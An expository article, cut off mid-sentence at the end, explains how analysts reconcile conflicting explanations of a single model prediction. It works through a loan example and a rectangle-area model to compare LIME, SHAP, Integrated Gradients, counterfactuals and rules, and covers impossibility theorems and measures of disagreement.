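# Inferring a Model's Decision Logic from Several Explanation Methods: The Work Left to the Human Analyst

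## What does an analyst do when comparing several explanations of one model?

Explainable AI is the study of why machine-learning models produce the outputs they do. Many models, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees, involve too many calculations for anyone to follow a prediction from start to finish, so over the past decade researchers have built dozens of explanation methods, which are algorithms that describe a model or one of its predictions. People who work with models often run several of these methods on the same prediction. The analyst is the person who reads the results to form a belief about the model's decision logic, meaning how it actually turns inputs into outputs.

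Lending is the field's stock example. Suppose a bank's model scores applicants from 0 to 100 and refuses anyone below 50. The average applicant scores 55. One applicant, who earns £30,000 a year and missed two payments last year, scores 39. An analyst at the bank runs four methods on the refusal and gets this:

- a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a score for its contribution to the prediction: missed payments −11, income −8, long credit history +3;
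- a counterfactual explanation, which is a small change to the input that would change the model's output: with an income of £45,000, the applicant would have got the loan;
- an if-then rule: if an applicant has two or more missed payments and earns under £35,000, the model refuses, in 97% of cases;
- a similar past case: someone on £31,000 with two missed payments, whom the model also refused.

The two incomes in the counterfactual come from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017); the other figures are invented. All four results can be true at once, although the attribution ranks missed payments first and the counterfactual omits them. The attribution divides the 16-point gap between this applicant and the average one among the input features. The counterfactual describes changes that would lead to approval, and whoever ran the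 search may have excluded missed payments because nobody can undo them. The rule describes a group of applicants who nearly all get the same decision, and the past case is one member of that group.

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, worked out the same kind of division for a real model, a small neural network trained on six features from a public set of home-credit applications. For one applicant with a score of 31, they produced a feature attribution, a counterfactual and a what-if curve, which plots how the applicant's score would change as a single feature varies. They checked which of four ordinary questions each explanation could help answer.

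| Question about the applicant | Feature attribution | Counterfactual | What-if curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which three features had the biggest impact on the score? | yes | no | no |
| Did the current value of a feature help or hurt? | yes | no | no |
| Would the score rise or fall if that feature increased? | no | no | yes |
| What could the applicant change to reach a score of 50? | no | yes | yes |

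The people involved in a loan want different things from an explanation. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) gives a loan officer similar past applicants, a refused applicant the few factors that could reverse the decision, and a bank executive an overview of the whole model. These explanations don't work well when swapped. *Generating User-friendly Explanations for Loan Denials using GANs* (2019) points out that an applicant's resemblance to "Person B" might help an engineer understand a refusal but is of little or no value to the person refused.

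### What the common methods output

LIME outputs a short list of features with weights. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin designed it to work on any model (*Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016). It makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more importance to copies closer to the original. The linear model's weights are the explanation. In one test, the model being explained sorted newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME's list for one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject.

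**SHAP** also outputs one score per feature, but the scores must add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases the scores on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint profit among the people who earned it. The scores of −11, −8 and +3 above are of this type and sum to −16.

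**Gradient methods** also give each input a score, often shown as a heat map over the pixels of an image. A gradient measures how fast the output would change if one input changed by a tiny amount, so it misses the contribution of a feature whose effect has levelled off. If a loan model stops adding points for income above £60,000, an applicant earning £90,000 gets a gradient of zero for income, even though the income helped. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed Integrated Gradients as a remedy in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It starts from a baseline, the reference input against which it measures each feature's contribution (such as a black image), and moves in a straight line to the real input, accumulating the gradients along the way. The scores sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the baseline and the real input.

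**Counterfactual methods** output changed feature values. Wachter and colleagues define these as values that would have produced a different score with all other variables held constant, and their ideal counterfactual alters as little as possible. There are usually several counterfactuals, and one may require several changes together. In *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering* (2021), a demonstration system listed three factors that all had to improve before a refused applicant could be approved. One was average account age, which had to rise from 73 months to 80.

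**Rule methods** output conditions under which the prediction holds. The best known is *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018). *MAnchors* (2025) defines the two numbers that describe a rule. Precision is how reliably the prediction stays the same among inputs that satisfy the rule (the 97% above), and coverage is how large that set of inputs is. The user sets a minimum precision, and the algorithm looks for the rule with the widest coverage among those that meet it.

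Prototype methods output examples. ProtoDash, an algorithm in the toolkit that Arya and colleagues released, picks a few representative cases from the data and gives each a weight. The reader has to work out how the cases are alike.

### Local and global, faithful and plausible

Every result in the loan example is a local explanation, meaning that it concerns one prediction. A global explanation describes the model's overall behaviour, for instance through a simpler model trained to copy the original or attributions averaged over thousands of applicants. When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, they warned that a feature that matters a great deal near one input may hardly matter across the model, and vice versa, so an analyst cannot safely infer one kind of explanation from the other. Missed payments, for example, could dominate predictions for people on £30,000 and count for almost nothing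 at £80,000.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model actually computes. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. The newsgroup list was an implausible way to tell atheists from Christians, but it was valuable because the classifier did rely on such words. A faithful explanation can therefore score poorly on a test of plausibility. One such test for image models measures how much of the attribution falls inside a box a person drew around the object. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that the object's surroundings sometimes contribute to the prediction too. For example, in an image of a butterfly on a leaf, their own method also highlighted pixels on the leaf.

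An explanation's faithfulness is hard to test. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) describes a common approach, which is to remove the features that the explanation ranks highest and measure how far the model's performance drops. But an input with features removed may be unlike anything in the training data, and performance may drop for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical test that could separate this effect from a fault in the model or the explanation method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reports that evaluations on the same benchmarks still reach incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

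*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) argues that an interpretation is also valuable as a guide to action, and that plausibility and usefulness should count alongside accuracy. This is partly right for an applicant who just wants a loan. But the advice to earn £45,000 is useful only if the model would approve the loan at that income, so the explanation must still be somewhat faithful to the model. An analyst who is checking whether the model relies on something it shouldn't needs a much more faithful explanation.

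### From outputs to a belief about the model

The software described so far leaves it to a person to form a belief about the model. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), a framework for describing how people and programs generate explanations, separates running an explanation method, which yields candidate evidence, from making sense of that evidence, which a person does. For an analyst with several methods, making sense of the evidence takes six steps.

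1. Choose the methods and their settings.
2. Read each output.
3. Decide whether the outputs are comparable.
4. Reconcile them.
5. Generalise from them to the model's decision logic.
6. Act.

Choosing which method to run and how to present its results is hard, as *MetaExplainer* (2025) notes. The analyst must also choose the settings, which matter as much as the method. LIME needs to know how many features to list, how many altered copies of the case to make and what counts as "close". Integrated Gradients needs a baseline. SHAP needs a set of background cases to average over, and that set changes what the scores explain. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that predicts the risk of death. If the background cases are older men, the scores explain why one older man's risk differs from that of other older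 men, rather than from everyone's. The bank's analyst can likewise compare the refused applicant with all applicants or only with successful ones. The program can compute either comparison, but the analyst has to decide which one is relevant.

The −8 for income means that this applicant's income, compared with the background cases, lowered the score by eight points. It does not mean that a higher income would add eight points, or show what would happen if the applicant took a better-paid job, which might also change other features. Sarpong and Commey stress that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference, and that these become causal effects only under assumptions that users rarely state and data rarely meet. A bar chart of the scores shows neither the reference nor the assumptions, so the analyst has to keep both in mind when reading it.

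**Comparing.** A LIME weight is a slope in a stand-in model, a SHAP score is a share of a gap, and a rule has no ranking in it at all. To set the rule beside the attribution, the analyst has to translate, perhaps by treating the features in the rule as the "important" ones. That is the analyst's own assumption. Among attributions the check is easier, because Sarpong and Commey trace the differences to five choices:

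- what it means for a feature to be absent;
- what reference the method compares the input with;
- what path it follows between the two;
- which neighbourhood counts as local;
- what quantity it passes back through the network.

Two attributions that differ on any of these may be measuring different things. An analyst may also need to compare attributions with rules, but *XALIGN* (2026) finds that well-known earlier systems, including Google's What-If Tool, do not explicitly support analyzing rules and attributions from the same model together.

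**Reconciling.** When two outputs are comparable but still differ, one method may have failed, or the model may behave in a complicated way around this applicant and each method may have caught part of it. *XALIGN* favours treating such differences as a source of insight into the model. They can be, but the analyst can't tell from the conflicting charts alone which situation applies.

**Generalising** is the largest inferential step. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that an Anchors rule with less than 100% precision is completely uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. Such a tree could satisfy the bank's 97% rule and still make any combination of decisions on a given sample of applicants. A rule with 100% precision does establish the model's decision for everyone it covers. The paper reaches similar conclusions for gradients and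 SHAP. These results describe the worst case. An analyst who knows that the model is a shallow tree, or who has tested it on thousands of other applicants, can conclude more, but mostly because of that extra knowledge.

A conclusion about this year's credit model may also no longer hold after the model is retrained, because two models with the same accuracy can give contradictory attributions for the same input, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out.

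After comparing the explanations, the analyst might clear the model for use, send it back for repair or advise the applicant. Each of these actions requires facts that the explanations do not contain. In Zhong's example, a counterfactual can come from a fully documented search and still lack any evidence that the person could make the change. Zhong proposes attaching a source, a scope, assumptions and limitations to every claim, so that a reader can trace a conclusion back and see the gaps. This does not make the claims true, and Zhong does not say that it does. Several people often make the decision together. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) reports on interviews with 22 practitioners. Much of the work they described consisted of people in different jobs comparing their mental pictures of the model.

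### Why not use one method, or a simpler model?

The most obvious reason to run several methods is that the four questions in the table above need more than one kind of explanation. Another is cross-checking, since a second method built on different assumptions might expose a flaw in the first. No single method is trusted enough to make the others unnecessary. Lundberg and Lee complained in 2017 that it was often unclear when one method was preferable to another. SHAP was meant to clarify this, and it did show that several existing methods belonged to one family. Nine years later, Sarpong and Commey still conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

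A more radical answer is to stop explaining opaque models and use ones that people can read. Lundberg and Lee grant that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. This approach can be practical in credit scoring. Zachary Lipton's 2016 essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* notes that the American credit-scoring company FICO trained its models with logistic regression, which gives each feature a single weight, and cited interpretability as a reason. With such a model there are no rival attributions to reconcile. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* extends the idea to much larger systems. Its training recipe fixes the list of concepts, the baseline and the way contributions add up before training begins, so that analysts can read every resulting model through the same interface.

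The objection is strong for a credit model with six features, but it weakens as models grow. Lipton argues that a linear model with enough features, or a deep enough decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even a single weight can be misleading. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity. A bank may also have a complicated approval process that it wants to keep, as Arya and colleagues assumed in their loan example. People misread simple models too. Hong and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which simpler, more transparent models did not necessarily improve people's understanding, and transparency sometimes made it harder for them to correct the model's mistakes.

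## Why do sound methods explain the same prediction differently?

Explanation methods conflict even on a model that only multiplies two numbers. For example, the model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ outputs 3 for the input (3, 1). If the inputs are the width and height of a rectangle in metres, the output is its area, and an attribution gives one score to the width and another to the height. The model is simple enough that anyone can check the scores by hand, and none of the scores below contains an error.

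### Scoring a rectangle

The gradient is the list of partial derivatives:

$$\nabla f(x)=\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1},\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_2}\right)=(x_2,\,x_1)$$

For a rectangle 3 metres wide and 1 metre high, the gradient of the area is (1, 3). Making the rectangle slightly wider adds 1 square metre per metre of extra width, and making it slightly taller adds 3 square metres per metre of extra height. A common variant, gradient times input, multiplies each derivative by the feature's current value, which gives (3, 3).

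Sarpong and Commey write LIME's fit of a simple model $g$ as

$$g^*=\arg\min_{g\in G}\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(P_z(x))-g(z)\big)^2+\Omega(g)$$

Here $z$ is a pattern of features switched on or off, $P_z(x)$ is the copy of the input altered in that way, $\pi_x(z)$ is that copy's weight, and $\Omega$ is a penalty that keeps $g$ simple. Now suppose the copies come instead from adding small random amounts $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ to the two inputs, independently and with ups and downs equally likely. The area becomes

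$$(3+\varepsilon_1)(1+\varepsilon_2)=3+\varepsilon_1+3\varepsilon_2+\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2$$

The last term is uncorrelated with both $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, so the best linear fit has slopes of (1, 3), the same as the gradient. With on-off copies, where "off" means zero, the area is 3 when both features are on and 0 otherwise. If all four copies count equally, the slopes are (1.5, 1.5). How the copies are altered can therefore change the scores even when the fitting procedure stays the same.

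Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The line from the baseline (0, 0) runs through the points $(3\alpha,\alpha)$, where the gradient is $(\alpha,3\alpha)$. The width gets $3\int_0^1\alpha\,d\alpha=1.5$ and the height gets $\int_0^1 3\alpha\,d\alpha=1.5$.

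Shapley values need a value function $v(S)$, which gives the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. With $d$ features in a set $N$, feature $i$ gets

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is what the feature adds when it joins the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible arrival orders in which exactly those features come before it. A rectangle's height and width can arrive in only two orders. If absent features take the value 0, the first to arrive adds nothing, because a rectangle with no height or no width has no area, and the second adds all 3. Averaging over the two orders gives (1.5, 1.5).

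We can start from (1, 0) instead. If we change the width first, it grows from 1 to 3 and adds nothing, and then the height adds 3. If we change the height first, it adds 1, and then the extra width adds 2. The averages are 1 for the width and 2 for the height.

A counterfactual explains how to change a decision, so suppose the model approves anything with an output of 2 or more. Cutting $x_2$ from 1 to just under 2/3 reverses the approval, and so does cutting $x_1$ from 3 to just under 2. The smallest single-feature change that reverses the approval is therefore the cut to $x_2$.

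| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | What the result means | What an analyst might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, or a linear fit to small symmetric changes | 1 | 3 | Change in output per unit of each feature, near this input | $x_2$ supplied three quarters of the output |
| Gradient times input | 3 | 3 | Slope multiplied by current value | Each score is a share of the output (they add up to 6) |
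| Integrated Gradients or Shapley, baseline (0, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 | Equal division of the rise from 0 to 3 | Without $x_2$ the output would still be 1.5 (it would be 0) |
| Shapley, baseline (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | Division of the same rise when $x_1$ starts at 1 | The model relies on $x_2$ twice as much as on $x_1$ |
| Counterfactual, cut-off 2 | no change | below 2/3 | Smallest single change that reverses the decision | $x_1$ could not have reversed the decision |

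The counterfactual also depends on the unit of measurement. In metres, the cut to the height is a third as large as the cut to the width, but in percentages the cuts are equal, since each feature has to lose just over a third of its value. The gradient has a similar problem, because the slope for the height drops from 3 to 0.03 when the height is measured in centimetres. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that a feature's units and zero point should not affect its attribution. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with a fixed baseline meet this requirement if the analyst converts the baseline along with the input.

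### Five choices that move the scores

Sarpong and Commey name five choices that separate attribution methods: the value function, the reference, the path, the perturbation distribution and the conservation rule. In the rectangle example, moving the reference from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changed the Shapley values, and changing the perturbation distribution from small random changes to on-off switching changed the linear fit.

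Zero is a popular baseline because it is easy to type, but it may have no meaning for a given feature. In their 2022 survey of Shapley algorithms, Chen and colleagues show that an all-zeros baseline can give counterintuitive scores for this reason. If a model stores sex as 0 for women and 1 for men, sex scores zero for every woman. If the codes are swapped, it scores zero for every man instead. A bank can also choose the baseline to exclude a feature from the explanation. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest giving the baseline the same age as the refused applicant, so that age scores zero and the explanation covers only things the applicant can change.

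Two methods that share a baseline can still disagree if they take different paths from it to the input. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values happened to agree on the rectangle, but they differ on $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at (5, 1), where the output is 216. Starting from (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives 180 to $x_1$ and 36 to $x_2$, while Shapley gives them 170 and 46. Integrated Gradients raises both features together in the ratio 5 to 1, and its scores here have the same ratio. Shapley changes each feature from 0 to its full value in a single jump and averages the resulting changes in output over the two orders.

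People often defend one of these methods with a uniqueness theorem, which proves that only that method has all the good properties on some list. Sundararajan and Najmi prove such a theorem for each method, and apart from technical conditions the two lists differ in a single property. Integrated Gradients has proportionality, which means that if the model depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the scores are proportional to the feature values. Shapley with a baseline instead has demand monotonicity, which means that if raising a feature never lowers the output, raising it never lowers that feature's score. Both properties sound reasonable, so an analyst who appeals to the theorems still has to choose between them.

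Methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT follow conservation rules as they work backwards through a neural network. They divide the output, or its difference from a reference output, among the units in the layer below, then divide those amounts again, keeping the total constant until they reach the input. The division can depend on how the network arranges its calculations. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate this with Deep SHAP, which applies the Shapley value layer by layer. Suppose a network computes $x_1x_2x_3$ with all three inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of zeros. The scores are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 if it multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$ first, but 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 if it multiplies $x_2$ by $x_3$ first. Both orders give the same output for every input, so the difference in scores is a defect for an analyst who wants to know how the output depends on the inputs. Applying the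 Shapley value to the whole function avoids this defect by giving each feature 1/3.

### When one feature copies another

Researchers disagree most sharply about the value function, which defines what it means for a feature to be "absent". Suppose the model is $f=x_1$ and, in the data, $x_2$ is always a copy of $x_1$, such as the same income taken from a second document. For one applicant both features are 10, and their average in the data is 4, so the prediction to explain is 6 above average.

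Interventional Shapley fills in absent features with values from background cases, ignoring any connection with the features that are present:

$$v(S)=E\big[f(x_S,X'_{\bar S})\big]$$

Here $\bar S$ stands for the absent features and $X'$ for a random background case. If only $x_2$ is present, the program still draws $x_1$ from the background, so the expected output stays at 4. The scores are 6 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.

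Conditional Shapley takes the average over cases that match the applicant on the features that are present:

$$v(S)=E\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big]$$

Now $x_2=10$ implies $x_1=10$, so the expected output rises to 10 once either feature is known. Each feature gets an attribution of 3, although the model does not use $x_2$.

An analyst might wrongly conclude from the conditional scores of 3 and 3 that the model uses both features. Sundararajan and Najmi warn about this mistake in fairness checks, where conditional scores can make a model look sensitive to a protected characteristic that the bank has correctly excluded. The analyst might make the opposite mistake with the interventional score of 0 and conclude that $x_2$ has nothing to do with who gets a loan, even though every applicant with a high $x_2$ gets a high output. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance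 measures* (2020) calls the disagreement over crediting unused features the "indirect influence" debate. Such credit can help expose a proxy, as in redlining, where a lender uses neighbourhood as a stand-in for race.

Both definitions have practical problems. The interventional calculation runs the model on pairs such as (10, 4), which never occur in the data, so the model has not been trained or tested on them. The conditional calculation requires an estimate of how all the features vary together. Sundararajan and Najmi show that a naive estimate can fail badly when none of an applicant's values appears anywhere else in the training data, which is common with continuous measurements. No other case then matches on any feature, and every feature gets the same score whatever the model does. They also trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used three of the ten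 features, but the conditional method gave nonzero scores to the other seven as well. Counting near matches as matches reduces the problem, but someone then has to decide how close a match must be.

The choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values may depend on what the analyst wants to learn, as Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argued with two experiments in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. In the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them with the average, one at a time in ranked order. The predicted odds of default fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking. In the second, they took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking found more of the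 40 because it also credited genes that the model had left out in favour of a correlated gene.

The gene result is better evidence than the loan result. In a linear model with weights $\beta_i$ and averages $\mu_i$, the interventional score is $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, which is how much the output changes when the feature moves to its average. The loan experiment therefore tested the interventional ranking against the same quantity used to produce it. The gene experiment tested the scores against a separate truth, though even there, changing the explanation method was not the only remedy. When the researchers switched to elastic net, a type of regression that spreads weight across correlated features, the interventional scores spread the credit too.

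Researchers still have no agreed default version of Shapley values. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard. Sarpong and Commey instead recommend reporting the interventional version by default for tree-based models of tabular data, and discussing the conditional version where the correlation is meaningful.

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) identifies two main sources of disagreement: interactions between features, as in the rectangle, and dependence between features, as with the copied income. Its software looks for regions of the data where both are weak. The paper sorts explanations by how much of an interaction each feature receives. With absent features set to zero, the rectangle's width scores 0 if it gets none of the interaction, 1.5 if it gets half, and 3 if it gets all of it. The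 paper also proves that when two explanations remove features in the same way, any difference between them comes from interactions. This analysis covers only methods that remove features, so it does not explain every mismatch. For example, on a linear model with no interactions, the gradient returns the weight $\beta_i$ and SHAP returns $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$.

### Eight methods as one kind of approximation

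Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, give a more general account that also covers gradients. They treat an explanation as a simple model $g$ that imitates the complicated model $f$ near the input $x_0$:

$$g^*=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;E_{\xi\sim Z}\;\ell(f,g,x_0,\xi)$$

$G$ is the set of simple models allowed, here linear ones. The distribution $Z$ describes the neighbourhood, meaning which altered versions of the input count and how often. The loss $\ell$ measures how far $g$ is from $f$ on those versions. They prove that eight popular methods fit this formula and differ only in neighbourhood and loss:

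- The plain gradient uses vanishingly small random changes. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies, uses larger ones, and so does C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous inputs.
- Integrated Gradients uses scaled-down versions of the input, from zero up to full size. Gradient times input uses only those closest to full size.
- LIME, KernelSHAP (the general-purpose way of computing SHAP scores) and occlusion (which removes one feature at a time) use on-off switching with different weights.

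C-LIME and the on-off methods minimise the squared difference in outputs, while the others match slopes. Two methods can therefore each imitate the model as well as a linear model can, over different sets of inputs, and still return different numbers.

In the rectangle example, the linear model with slopes (1, 3) that is exact at the input is $g=x_1+3x_2-3$, which differs from the true area by $(x_1-3)(x_2-1)$. At (3.1, 1.1) it gives 3.40, close to the true area of 3.41, but at (0, 0) it gives −3, and an area can't be negative. The Shapley scores from (0, 0) correspond to a different linear model, which is exact at (0, 0) and (3, 1) but gives an area of 1.5 for a rectangle 3 metres wide with no height.

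Han and colleagues generalise this in what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Any explanation, however good in one neighbourhood, has a worst error of at least $d(f,G)$ in some other neighbourhood. Here $d(f,G)$ is the smallest worst-case error that any model in $G$ could achieve over all inputs. If $f$ is linear, $d(f,G)$ is zero and the bound is trivial. The further $f$ is from linear, the more the choice of neighbourhood matters.

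They also tested the methods on a neural network that predicted life expectancy from 20 national statistics. For 100 inputs, they altered the features that each explanation ranked as least important and measured how much the prediction changed. If an explanation is good, the change should be small. When they set these features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added random noise, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. A faithfulness test therefore also uses a particular neighbourhood, and methods that use the same one tend to score better on it.

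Han and colleagues propose choosing among methods with a test called model recovery, in which the explanation of a linear model should return that model. On continuous data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass. The other five methods return each weight multiplied by the feature's value, and Han and colleagues advise against using them unmodified on such data. The test assumes that the analyst wants slopes, so this advice doesn't suit an analyst who wants each feature's contribution to the score. For example, a feature with a weight of 2 and a value of 5 contributes 10 points, and that analyst would rather see 10 than 2. The framework also leaves out some widely used methods, including DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM, which makes heat maps for image models, and its proofs concern attributions, not rules or counterfactuals.

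### What the impossibility theorem rules out

A feature's score does not show how the output will change when the feature changes, as with the −8 for income in the loan example. Two models with a single input show why. In model A, the output equals the input. In model B, the output rises by 2 per unit until the input reaches 2, then falls by 1 per unit. Both models output 0 at an input of 0 and 3 at an input of 3. If the baseline input is 0, an attribution method whose scores add up to the change in output from the baseline must give the feature a score of 3 in both models. But increasing the input slightly from 3 raises A's output and lowers B's.

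*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) turns this observation into a theorem about models with any number of features. The theorem has three conditions.

- The method is complete and linear. Complete means that the scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline. Linear means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear.
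- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline puts some probability on values outside the neighbourhood the analyst is asking about.
- The set of possible models is rich enough. Whatever behaviour the analyst wants to test for in the neighbourhood, the set must contain every continuous model that behaves that way there and consists of two linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

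The analyst sees only the scores for one input and has to decide between two behaviours, such as "the output rises with income" and "the output falls with income". Call the first the null hypothesis. Specificity is the probability of accepting it when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true, each taken for the least favourable model. Under the three conditions,

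$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss does equally well, with 0.5 for both. The proof shows that every combination of score and behaviour near the input occurs in some model in the set, so the score cannot be used to tell which of the two hypotheses is true.

The theorem concerns the worst-case model, so SHAP could still do better on the networks people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks on each and explaining 20 inputs per network. They used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than chance on some tabular tasks, probably because both tasks concern behaviour close to the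 input. On images, every method was near chance, but each pixel counted as a separate feature, so these results are weak evidence about whether a heat map highlights the right region.

Despite the theorem, attributions recover a model's behaviour if the model is linear. A gradient can also reliably show whether the model is sensitive to a feature, provided the change in that feature is small enough. SHAP may also be reliable under assumptions that restrict the possible models, although limiting how steeply the output can change is not enough. In all cases, the scores still correctly give one way of dividing the difference between this output and the baseline output.

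It also leaves the most direct method, which is to change the feature and run the model again. Suppose the output cannot change faster than a known rate $L$, and the analyst wants to detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$. Bilodeau and colleagues show that $n$ random trials find it with probability of at least

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and never raise a false alarm. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect an effect more than 90% of the time. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so this is practical for a handful of suspicious features but not for a whole image.

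The theorem shows that scores from complete and linear attribution methods, whether they agree or not, cannot guarantee an answer about the effect of changing a feature. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as showing that no attribution method can have a small set of reasonable properties at once, which makes disagreement unavoidable, but the theorem doesn't prove that. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear, and they agree exactly on the rectangle.

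Later work extends the negative results. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features fail even on very simple functions if the features include one correlated group, and that scores for whole groups can succeed. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* conjectures that only simple models can have useful local explanations for every input. If so, attributions are least dependable on the complicated models that people most want to explain.

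### Asking which method is right

Sarpong and Commey argue that the question of which attribution is correct is usually ill-posed, and the rectangle example supports them. Someone with a little extra material who wants to know which side to lengthen needs the gradient. Someone comparing this rectangle with an earlier one needs a Shapley value with the earlier one as the baseline. Someone who needs to get the area below 2 with the smallest cut to one side needs the counterfactual. A method can be right only relative to a purpose like these. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly conclude that analysts should define the task concretely, then look for a method that performs it.

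Some explanations are still worse than others. In experiments that Sarpong and Commey describe, researchers replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random numbers, and guided backpropagation, a method for producing heat maps, still gave visually similar maps. A heat map that hardly depends on what the model has learned cannot explain the model, whatever the analyst's purpose. A program can also compute the right quantity inaccurately, for instance by estimating Shapley values from too few samples. And once the analyst has chosen a neighbourhood and a loss, Han and colleagues' formula identifies a best linear explanation.

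Sarpong and Commey go further and state the principle that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, baseline, path and perturbation distribution. Otherwise, they say, it reflects those choices. This is good advice for an analyst who doesn't know how the scores were computed, but too strong as a general rule. For any linear model, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline give identical scores. On the rectangle they give (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), which proves that the model is not linear. An analyst who knows what each method computes can therefore learn about the model from their disagreement, even when the methods make different choices.

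The purpose of an explanation narrows the analyst's options but doesn't always leave only one. If a refused applicant wants to know why, interventional scores are more suitable than conditional ones because the applicant is asking about this bank's model. The analyst still has to choose the background cases. If the applicant only wants to know whether earning £45,000 would be enough, the analyst can run the model once with that income and skip the attribution.

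## How often do explanations disagree, and how is disagreement measured?

Most discussion of how often explanations disagree goes back to *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), for which Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used methods such as LIME, SHAP and gradients at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. The researchers named this conflict between explanations of the same prediction the disagreement problem. They also ran a separate online study, in which 14 of 19 practitioners said they met such conflicts in their daily work, and three of the other five said they had never really paid attention.

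The interviewees broadly agreed on what counts as disagreement:

- 21 relied on the set of top features, usually the first five to ten, and objected when two methods gave different sets.
- 19 checked whether each top feature pushed the prediction up or down.
- 18 checked the order of the top features.
- 16 checked the relative order of particular features they cared about, such as salary and credit score.

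Twenty-four of the 25 said that raw scores from different methods, such as LIME and SHAP, are not comparable. They still expected the methods to agree on which features mattered most and in what order.

### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four of them look only at each explanation's top $k$ features, ranked by the size of their scores regardless of sign. Suppose two methods explain the same loan decision, and their top three features are:

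- first method: income (+), debt (−), age (+);
- second method: debt (−), income (+), tenure (+).

| Measure | What it calculates | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top $k$ features that appear in both lists | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both lists at the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 2/3 |
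| Signed rank agreement | Share that appear in both lists at the same position and with the same sign | 0 |

Income and debt are in both lists with matching signs, but they have swapped places, so neither counts towards rank agreement.

The last two measures compare rankings of any set of features the analyst chooses. Suppose each method ranks fourth the one feature missing from its top three, so the full orders are income, debt, age, tenure and debt, income, tenure, age. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones:

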